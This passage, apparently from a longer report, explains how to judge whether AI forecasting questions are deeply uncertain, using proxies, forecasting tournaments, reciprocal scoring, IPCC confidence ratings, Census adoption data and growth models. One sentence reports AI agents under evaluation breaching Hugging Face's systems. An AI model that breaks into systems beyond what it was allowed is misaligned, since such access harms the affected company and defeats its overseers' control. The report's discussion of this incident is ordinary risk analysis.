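| The system fails | 9% | 25% | 16 points | Wait; pilot |

A pass would barely change the gap between the median advisers' estimates, but the advisers would agree on what to do because both estimates would be above the 22% threshold. A failure would narrow the gap by ten points, but they would still recommend different things. The ministry should therefore check each possible result against its thresholds before looking at the size of the gap.

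### Searching for better questions

A proxy may seem not to exist only because nobody has looked hard enough. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a search method called conditional trees. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewee then named an event that would change this estimate a lot and was at least 10% likely to happen by an early date such as 2030, and did the same for later dates. The result is a tree in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely.

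The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact resolution rules. If an event seemed almost certain or impossible, they adjusted its thresholds to keep the outcome uncertain. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk.

The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The most informative of these asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict the lives of a country's people, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

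This is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to a proxy's value, but the researchers still found no near-term event that would settle much. The most informative question in the comparison, at 6.34%, was about large numbers of deaths caused by AI and doesn't resolve until 2050. The ratings also came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about the risk, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute and may be wrong about how they would react to an event. The researchers hope to compare predicted and actual changes of mind when the first questions resolve in 2030. Until then, anyone can use *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus that runs until July 2100, to forecast extinction alongside four of the most informative questions.

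### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

A resolved question can also help indirectly, by showing whose judgement to trust. If the most accurate forecasters of the next three years held similar views about 2100, a planner would have reason to give those views more weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute could test this once 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

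| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

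Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

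The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

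Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-run risks by 2100, so the tournament gives a planner little reason to prefer either camp's estimate of catastrophe. The result doesn't rule out a link. The questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, and many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

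The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids an argument about the definition of AGI, but someone who distrusts Bostrom's judgement could accept the result and keep their own view on whether AGI exists.

### Proxies that expire

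Even a well-chosen proxy may stop being useful before the decision is made. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but changes of that size don't explain the difference. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems.

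In July 2025, two advisers could reasonably have bet on whether AI would solve half of Tier 4 by the end of 2026. Fourteen months later the result was no longer in doubt, but researchers in that October's Cybernews poll still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. They disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently, which a mathematics score can't resolve.

Sometimes a proxy becomes outdated while people are still forecasting it. This nearly happened to a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey about the software tasks AI could complete at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast for December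 and was close to the experts'. The experts' median date for AGI in the same survey was 2050.

Views of AI's longer-run effects have moved more slowly than these scores. The previous summer, the institute had asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-level scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Respondents may have changed their answers so little because they had already expected much of the progress that came in between.

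A test's upper limit can also be too low to show whether the event has happened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Suppose the advisers had agreed that a 50% time horizon of one working month would change their minds. If an AI system reached that horizon now, METR would be unable to confirm it.

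Faults in a test can make forecasters look wrong. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI fixes problems in real software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected a score of around 90%, but the best systems reached about 80%. Epoch doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because other studies had put the error rate at 5–10%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI's February 2026 audit found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so the test may have held the scores down.

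*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends adding new questions every month, keeping some of them secret, and watching for events in real work, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. These events should stay informative for longer, but they are harder to verify. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but they may be reluctant to share the figures.

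### Scoring forecasters against one another

If no event will settle the question in time, forecasts can be scored against other people's forecasts instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same.

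*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test of reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. Researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three conditions for ten forecasting tasks. One group was scored against the real outcome, another was scored against other forecasters' answers, and the third received no reward for accuracy. The group scored against other forecasters was almost as accurate as the group scored against the outcome, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group. According to the review, the set-up was closer to a related method than to reciprocal scoring proper, so the support is partly indirect. In another study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies not chosen.

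Karger and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Everyone can win by giving the same lazy answer, such as zero. People who think the other group is biased have an incentive to copy its bias, and people with private evidence have an incentive to ignore it if the other group won't have it. Large teams reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

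The method can hide a real disagreement, which is a bigger problem for classification. Suppose the ministry divides its twelve advisers into these two teams, and everyone knows roughly what the others think.

| Team | Private estimates (%) | Median | Best answer if the other team is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8, 12, 18, 25, 30, 65 | 21.5% | 17.5% |
| Two | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 | 17.5% | 21.5% |

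The engineer who believes 65% earns most by answering 17.5%, and the economist who believes 5% earns most by answering 21.5%. All the answers would fall below the 22% threshold, so the ministry would see twelve advisers in favour of waiting, although five privately favour the pilot.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that pays forecasters without observing the outcome. Forecasters take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and after every turn the market has a fixed chance of closing. With a 5% chance, it closes after 20 forecasts on average. Most participants are paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, while the last few receive a flat fee. The market uses the final forecast in place of the actual outcome because the final forecaster has seen the most information.

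Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the proof assumes that all participants share a prior and know that they share it, and the ministry's economists and engineers may disagree because their priors differ. A market could still encourage them to research the question. Before the ministry measures how far they disagree, though, it should also collect their private estimates, with no reward for matching anyone else's.

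## Weighing the signs together

The ministry now has a result for each of the five signs and needs a single verdict. Counting the signs, and calling the question deeply uncertain if four of the five are present, could mislead it, because a sign can be present for reasons unrelated to deep uncertainty and two signs can reflect the same fact.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

No single sign is enough to show that a question lies in deep uncertainty. Suppose someone promises to toss a fair coin on 31 December 2035. There is no near-term proxy, because nothing that happens before then will help predict the result, but the toss isn't deeply uncertain, because everyone agrees that the chance of heads is 50%. Each of the other signs also has a common explanation other than deep uncertainty.

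| Sign | Commonest innocent explanation | Check that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, lasting disagreement | People understood the question differently | Ask each person what would count as a yes, correct any misreadings and collect private answers again |
| Conflicting models | One model contains an error or uses old data | Give every model the same data and run it on past years |
| Answers that change with the wording | The same change would move answers to almost any question | Ask an easier question in the same two versions and compare the effects |
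| No agreed reference class | The question is too broad, and a class would fit part of it | Split the question and search again for each part |
| No near-term proxy | Nobody has looked properly | Ask people on both sides which event before the decision would change their estimates |

A check may explain only part of a sign. When two engineers corrected their misreadings, the interquartile range of the advisers' answers fell from 58.5 points to 26. The ministry should weigh only the remaining 26 points.

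Lasting disagreement and conflicting models should count for more than the other three signs, because they come closest to the definition of deep uncertainty. If the advisers all agree but have no model, no reference class and no proxy, the ministry should check whether they have copied one another.

### Signs that share a cause

Disagreement, conflicting models and unstable answers may all come from a single gap in knowledge, the lack of a reference class. Without one, advisers may disagree because each reasons from a favourite comparison. Models may conflict because their builders have no record to test them against, and people's answers may be unstable because they have no familiar figure to report. Conflicting models can also cause disagreement, if the economists have read one and the engineers another.

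Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

Odds after two signs = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Here *L*₁ is the share of deep questions that show the first sign, divided by the share of other questions that show it. *L*₂ is the same ratio for the second sign, calculated only among questions that show the first. If each sign alone would triple the odds, both together multiply them by nine only if the signs are independent. If the two signs always appear together, *L*₂ is 1 and the odds only triple.

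Suppose 60 of 100 questions in deep uncertainty have no agreed reference class, compared with 20 of 100 other questions. Lacking one then triples the odds that a question is in deep uncertainty. If experts also disagree about 60 questions in the first group and 20 in the second, the two signs can still overlap to different degrees.

| How the signs are related | Deep questions with both | Other questions with both | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a question with both is deep |
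|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent within each group | 36 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Partly overlapping | 48 | 10 | 4.8 | 83% |
| One repeats the other | 60 | 20 | 3 | 75% |

The error grows with the number of signs. Five independent signs of this strength would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to 99.6%. If all five had the same cause, the chance would still be 75%.

Nobody has measured these ratios for real questions, so the ministry can't calculate a verdict this way. But it can find out roughly how much two signs overlap by asking each adviser what they would answer if everyone accepted the 11% that comes from counting years of AI research. If the engineers' median drops from 40% to 15%, most of their disagreement with the economists comes from the reference class problem. If it drops only to 33%, the engineers have other grounds for their view, and the disagreement is mostly separate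 evidence.

Suppose it drops to 33%, and the engineers explain that cheap software will force employers to reorganise quickly, while the economists think employers will take their time. The two models the ministry compared differ on the same point, so the disagreement between advisers and the conflict between models should count as one finding. The advisers have rival accounts of how employers behave, and they can't agree on which past cases to count, so the ministry still has two largely separate reasons to call the uncertainty deep.

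It then goes back to the definition and asks whether the parties can agree on a model and a probability before March. This takes judgement, so several people should write down their verdicts privately before discussing them.

### Does the uncertainty change the choice?

A question can be deeply uncertain without making the decision any harder. The test is whether the best action differs between the lowest and highest defensible probabilities. If an agency can spend $5 million on a precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss, the precaution pays when the chance of the loss is above 5%.

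| Chance of the loss | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | −$4 million |
| 5% | $5 million | 0 |
| 8% | $8 million | $3 million |
| 25% | $25 million | $20 million |

If the defensible probabilities run from 1% to 25%, the agency can't tell whether to buy the precaution until it narrows the range or finds a more robust option. If they run from 8% to 25%, it should buy the precaution, because every probability in that range justifies it. The question can still be deeply uncertain, since the agency's experts may have no shared model and no prospect of agreeing on a number.

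The agency should check how easily that conclusion could change. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, it is worth its cost only when the probability is above 10%, and the agency can no longer decide from the range of 8% to 25% alone. A larger precaution that is worth its cost only above 15% would also need a separate test. Helgeson makes the related point that dividing the future at a single threshold suits the option for which the analyst chose it but may suit others less well. Each side of the threshold also groups together very different outcomes, so a city could know that its reservoir will fall short without knowing by how much.

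The result also depends on which probabilities count as defensible, so the agency should choose its advisers before it sees their figures and ask each to defend their estimate under questioning.

Smith and Stern also suggest that a probability should be robust, meaning that the person who holds it doesn't expect it to change substantially. An expert who knows that her figure is flimsy may reasonably refuse to bet on it. They think that asking whether a probability is below some small threshold can help to tell scientists with minority views from lobbyists. Such scientists will rarely give zero probability to anything physically possible, while a lobbyist may claim complete certainty.

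This test often takes the least work, so it can come first. If every defensible probability favours the same action, the ministry can act without finishing the other tests. For the retraining decision, the advisers' latest estimates run from 5% to 65%. This range includes the 22% threshold between waiting and the pilot, so the choice between those two depends on the probability.

### Finer grades than "deep"

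Climate scientists have had to describe uncertainty to governments for decades, and they use finer grades than yes or no. The best-known scheme belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks IPCC authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate the agreement as low, medium or high.

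If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the authors state a probability or a level of confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their ratings of the evidence and agreement. The note also tells authors not to use "about as likely as not", its term for a probability of 33% to 66%, to mean that they don't know. The ministry would break this rule if it averaged estimates of 10% and 80% and announced that automation was "about as likely as not".

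Rating evidence and agreement separately would help with the first sign, because a measure of spread shows only agreement. The 241 language models that mostly answered about 10% would rate high on agreement. But Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines, and the models had learned from much of the same text. Advisers who disagree despite having plenty of evidence probably interpret it differently, so another study may not help.

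The IPCC's scheme wouldn't replace the five signs. It rates findings without reference to a particular decision or deadline, so a finding could be rated low in agreement because of a difference that wouldn't change anyone's choice. It also doesn't explain why agreement is low.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the nearest counterpart to the IPCC for AI, could use such ratings. Its 40 experts, appointed by the UN General Assembly, have a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel's preliminary report presents the broad consensus of its members. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

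Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's report smooths over the disagreements it was meant to show. The criticism seems fair. The report has a section on gaps in the evidence, but a consensus rule could exclude questions on which experts have evidence and still disagree, and governments need to know about these questions. The panel could include them without pretending to have an answer by using a rating such as "medium evidence, low agreement".

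In 2005, Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai proposed a second scheme, which grades how precise a statement the assessor can defend. The IPCC's guidance cites them for a similar list. The assessor starts with a full probability distribution and moves to less precise statements until the evidence supports one. For the ministry, the grades might look like this.

| Most precise defensible statement | Invented example |
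|---|---|
| A full distribution | A probability for every possible share of office hours that AI will work unsupervised in 2035 |
| A range | The share will very probably be between 5% and 60% |
| An order of magnitude | The share will be closer to 10% than to 1% or 100% |
| A direction | The share will be higher than it is today |
| Arguments for both directions | Office jobs could increase because cheaper services attract customers, or decrease because each service needs fewer staff |
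| Admitted ignorance | Nobody can give a plausible account of which new kinds of office work will exist |

These grades show that people can still know something under deep uncertainty. Advisers who can't agree on a range may still agree that AI's share of office work will rise, which could be enough to justify starting a yearly survey of employers. But the scheme works best for quantities. To use it, the ministry has to ask what the share of office hours will be rather than whether it will pass one half, and the answer may not settle the original question.

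### The dispute over the label

Many forecasters would rather have a rough probability than a statement that a question is deeply uncertain. Two officials can agree that there is "a serious possibility" of an accident when one means 5% and the other means 40%. Giving numbers would reveal the difference. It would also let others score their forecasts later, which gives both officials a reason to think carefully.

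Critics answer that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls this "pseudo-quantification" and argues that it makes speculation seem legitimate. A forecaster may know how weak an estimate is, but the official who reads it in a briefing probably won't. Smith and Stern think it foolhardy to act as if the best available probabilities were robust when nobody believes they are. In their view, people can use Bayes' theorem to manipulate probabilities correctly but not to judge whether a probability is good enough to guide a decision.

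The forecasters' argument about scoring is weakest for deep questions, because the scores often arrive after the decision. Their argument for clarity is stronger, because it doesn't depend on learning the outcome. Much of the harm the critics describe comes from publishing a single number without the disagreement behind it. A reasonable compromise is for the ministry to collect a probability from every adviser, publish the whole spread with their reasons, and state that no agreed figure exists. This won't remove the danger, because a journalist can still calculate the average and print it by itself.

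People can also misuse the label to delay a decision. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter about the IPCC's methods, explains that governments approve the summary of each IPCC report sentence by sentence. At the 2021 meeting, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" and repeatedly questioned statements that lacked calibrated wording or figures. They often urged the meeting to delete text if the report's authors couldn't quantify or at least clarify it. The chapter interprets this as a way to slow the proceedings and raise doubts. The report's authors defended some statements and edited others. The IPCC had introduced calibrated wording to make its reports clearer, but it also gave delegates more to dispute.

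The same chapter suggests that a formal scheme can cause a report to leave out important things. A key finding needs a rating, so knowledge that doesn't fit the ratings tends not to become one. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its assessments, although it noted the omission. A city that builds sea walls for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise may be badly unprepared if the rise reaches the top of that range.

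An official who wants to do nothing could similarly misuse the claim that a risk from AI is deeply uncertain to argue against acting. Doing nothing is also a choice, and in the example of the $5 million precaution, it is the better one only if the risk is below 5%. A range from 1% to 25% doesn't show that it is. Smith and Stern argue that large uncertainty doesn't mean small risk, and that people who want to act as if the risk were small should provide evidence that it is.

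The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a similar position in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat uncertainty about one as evidence that people will be able to keep control.

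Deep uncertainty also doesn't show that a risk is large. Smith and Stern wrote about climate change, where they thought science had already established that strong warming would do great harm. For some of the most extreme risks from AI, people still disagree about whether the proposed mechanism is plausible. So calling a risk deeply uncertain is not enough to justify either waiting or an expensive ban. Officials and campaigners still have to compare these and other options across the defensible range. Waiting may bring better evidence, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that it may arrive too late to inform decisions.

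### Recording the verdict

The IPCC requires its authors to provide a "traceable account" of how they rated the evidence and agreement behind each finding. The ministry needs a similar record so that a later official can challenge the verdict without repeating all the work. Here is a completed form for its question.

| Entry | What the ministry records |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI systems do more than half of office work, without a person checking each result, by 31 December 2035? |
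| Date of the verdict | 15 January 2027 |
| Decision | In March, choose between waiting, a pilot and the full service |
| Disagreement | Present. After two weeks of discussion, the medians are 13.5% for economists and 40% for engineers |
| Models | Present, but weak evidence. Two models give 1% and 93%, and nobody has tested either on past years |
| Wording | Present. The two versions give 35% and 18% after removing the baseline effect |
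| Reference class | No agreed class. Three ways of counting give 1%, 11% and 45% |
| Near-term proxy | One partial proxy. An audit of benefit claims reports in February, but only a pass would bring the median economist and engineer to the same choice |
| Shared causes | The disagreement and the conflict between models both come from rival views of employers |
| Effect on the choice | Waiting and the pilot both remain possible |
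| Classification | Deep |
| Confidence | Medium, because the models are untested and some of the signs overlap |
| What would reverse it | The parties accept one reference class or tested model, and all agree to plan with the probability it gives |
| Next review | When the audit reports in February |

The confidence entry describes how well the evidence supports the classification, not how likely AI is to do most office work. The IPCC's guidance likewise warns against reading confidence levels as probabilities. The person who fills in the form should give a reason for the level, because "medium" means little without one.

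The entry on what would reverse the verdict has to describe something other people could observe. If the entry were just "better evidence", an official could keep the classification forever by calling each new study insufficient. The ministry should also separate events that would change the classification from events that would change only the choice. For example, if the AI system passes the audit in February, the ministry could start the pilot in March, but it would still have no agreed probability and should keep the classification.

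## Three AI questions classified

The labour ministry and its advisers are invented, but the same procedure can classify questions people really ask. Three such questions are how many American firms will report using AI at the end of 2027, how much AI will raise American economic growth by 2050, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century.

### How many firms will report using AI?

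Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains that each round goes to about 200,000 businesses, of which about 20,000 replied in late 2025. The question is what share of businesses with employees will answer yes for the last two-week period of 2027. Suppose a training company will double its courses for small firms if the share passes 35%.

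The survey originally asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, an American research group, the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results since then.

| Two weeks ending | Share of businesses using AI |
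|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 11 January 2026 | 18.2% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 12 July 2026 | 21.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The Bureau changed the definition when it changed the question, so the jump from 10% to 17.3% is not an example of the third sign, answers that change with the wording. A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Such firms are common. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among firms in the European Union that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only about 21% in production.

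Real growth explains little of the jump. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted an exploratory trend to the old series and found growth of 4.4 points a year in its last part. At that rate, growth would account for half a point of the roughly seven-point jump over the six weeks between the last old result and the first new one. The firms were also reporting what they had done, so the jump isn't evidence of unsettled opinions.

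The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, this time because of an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI" with an explanation that this is the new name for AI. The examples changed too, but the meaning stayed much the same. The share barely moved, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, though this isn't a clean test because the Bureau didn't assign the wording at random.

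Other surveys give far higher figures, mostly because they measure something else, so people who cite different figures may still agree completely about how firms use AI. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with the 41% of workers who used generative AI at work and the 78% of the labour force who worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting the Census survey's own answers by employment raised the share from 18% to 32%.

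With the definition fixed, an analyst can extend the series to the end of 2027 in several ways.

| Method | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the pace of November 2025 to May 2026 | 31% |
| Straight line at the pace of the whole year | 34% |
| S-shaped curve, with the odds growing at a steady rate | 37% |
| Straight line at the pace since May 2026 | 38% |
| Steady percentage growth | 39% |

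These simple models differ by only eight points. The survey also provides its own reference class, because it asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares these forecasts with the results. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and recently close to what they expected. For example, Bonney and colleagues report that around the end of 2025, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and in July 2026 between 21.5% and 21.8% were. Later forecasts were slightly less accurate. In surveys up to early May, no more than 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but 25% were using it in early November, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

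Earlier technologies are a looser guide. Electricity and personal computers took decades to spread, which makes a rise from 25% to 70% in fourteen months unlikely. AI may spread faster, since a firm can start using it through a web browser without rewiring a factory. The company doesn't have to decide now whether it will, because new results arrive every two weeks, and by mid-2027 firms will be giving their own forecasts for the end of the year.

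This question is well characterised. A forecast centred on 35%, with an 80% chance that the share will be between 29% and 42%, covers the estimates from all five methods and leaves some room for error. The training company still can't tell whether the share will pass its 35% threshold, but two analysts who accept the record should both put the chance near one half.

The main argument against this verdict is that the series is short and its trend may be changing. Growth since May 2026 has been more than twice as fast as in the six months before. The survey also draws a new sample each year, and about one firm in ten said in late 2025 that it didn't know whether it used AI. But a few odd results are weak evidence of a turning point. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms' use of AI slowing. Under the broader wording, the share among firms with at least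 250 employees then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

The classification would change if firms' six-month forecasts began to miss by ten points or more and nobody could explain why. If the Bureau replaced its question with a list of AI products, the analyst would have to restate the forecast for the new definition, but the change wouldn't deepen the uncertainty.

### Forecasts of growth in 2050

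Answering "How much will AI raise growth by 2050?" requires comparing the actual economy with one in which AI didn't advance, which nobody will ever observe. An analyst can test a related question: how fast will real GDP (the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation) grow on average from 2045 to 2049, and how much does that depend on progress in AI? Suppose a pension office wants to know whether it can budget for growth of 3.5% a year, and a legislature considering a fund to share out sudden wealth wants to know how likely growth above 8% is.

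Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put much the same question to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study from October 2025 to February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average. Participants first forecast growth given everything they expected to happen, then forecast it for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

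| Group | Median forecast, 2025–2029 | Median forecast, 2045–2049 | Same period, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The middle columns suggest that the first sign is absent. The groups' median forecasts for 2045–2049 differ by at most half a percentage point, though all are above 1.7%, the typical long-run forecast from governments and private forecasters. But the medians don't show the disagreement within each group, which Karger and colleagues found to be larger than the differences between groups. The range also widens when people assume rapid progress. In that scenario, the economists' combined answers gave a 10% chance of growth above about 8.4% in 2045–2049. The AI experts' answers were higher, and the researchers capped them at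 10% growth, so the published spread leaves out the highest forecasts.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. They contrast this with Cunningham's earlier argument that most of the dispute was about how fast AI would improve. If that were so, people should largely agree once a scenario fixes AI's abilities. People who accept the same scenario and still expect different results probably have different models of AI's effects.

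The similar medians may also depend on how unlikely the economists thought rapid progress was. On average, they gave it a 14% chance. Treating the medians as if one person had given them all, we can work out that this person expects growth of about 2.3% without rapid progress:

0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 2.5%

If the same person raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall forecast would be about 2.9%. The forecast would then depend much more on the effects of very capable AI, which economists disagree about most. Faster progress in AI could therefore deepen the uncertainty, even if everyone agreed that the progress had happened.

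The sample is a weakness. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference, but it can't show what the nonrespondents believed. Nobody has had the participants debate one another and then surveyed them again, so we don't know whether the disagreement would last.

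Polls of economists point the same way. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the following two decades. Barry Eichengreen thought the timing was about right, given how long earlier technologies took to have an effect. Richard Thaler thought the increase unlikely and asked why AI should raise growth if the internet and smartphones had not noticeably done so. Caroline Hoxby wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain," and said she had seen no convincing analysis. Her answer is particularly relevant to classification because, in a poll that offers only degrees of agreement, someone without a model can look like someone with a middling forecast.

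### Task-based and explosive models

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a small effect. As Karger and colleagues report, he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In its simplest form, a task-based estimate of this kind multiplies two numbers:

Rise in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

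For example, a 14% saving on 5% of tasks raises productivity by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year over ten years. Acemoglu's figure is small because he thinks most of the tasks AI could affect are worth little, can't yet be automated reliably, or both. Other researchers who start from tasks but make different assumptions about adoption and automation get between 0.25 and 1.3 points a year.

At the other extreme, Karger and colleagues cite a review by Trammell and Korinek of models in which AI automates research as well as production. A bigger economy can then afford more machine researchers, whose discoveries make it grow faster still. The following simplified version shows how much depends on this feedback:

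Growth rate = 2.5% × (size of the economy ÷ its size in 2027)^φ

If φ is 0, growth stays at 2.5%. If φ is below 0, growth slows as the economy expands, for example because new ideas become harder to find. If φ is above 0, growth keeps speeding up until the formula gives an infinite economy.

| φ | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
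| 1 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 18% |

The two kinds of model differ mainly in their assumptions about how much human work AI can replace, especially whether it can replace research. Any work that only people can do may limit total output. Suppose people still have to do half of all work, no faster than today, and the economy needs both halves in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast machines could only double output per worker, which is growth of at most 3.1% a year over 23 years. If people have to do only a tenth of the work, output per worker could rise tenfold, or 10.5% a year over the same period.

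The models conflict partly because they address different cases. Acemoglu estimates the near-term effect of what he considers realistic adoption, while the explosive-growth models assume that AI can replace people almost everywhere. Each could be right about its own case. But survey respondents disagreed even about the same scenarios, so the second sign is present, although the gap between 0.07 points and explosive growth exaggerates the disagreement.

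### Electricity, computing and the industrial revolution

To explain why great advances in AI might raise growth only modestly, the economists in the survey often compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to affect productivity. People who expect explosive growth can instead point to the industrial revolution, when growth itself sped up. The table applies three of these comparisons to the 1.7% long-run forecast. The figures for the industrial revolution are very rough.

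| Reference class | What happened | Growth around 2050 if AI is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 40 years passed between the first public power stations and the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s | 1.7%, if AI's surge comes after 2050 |
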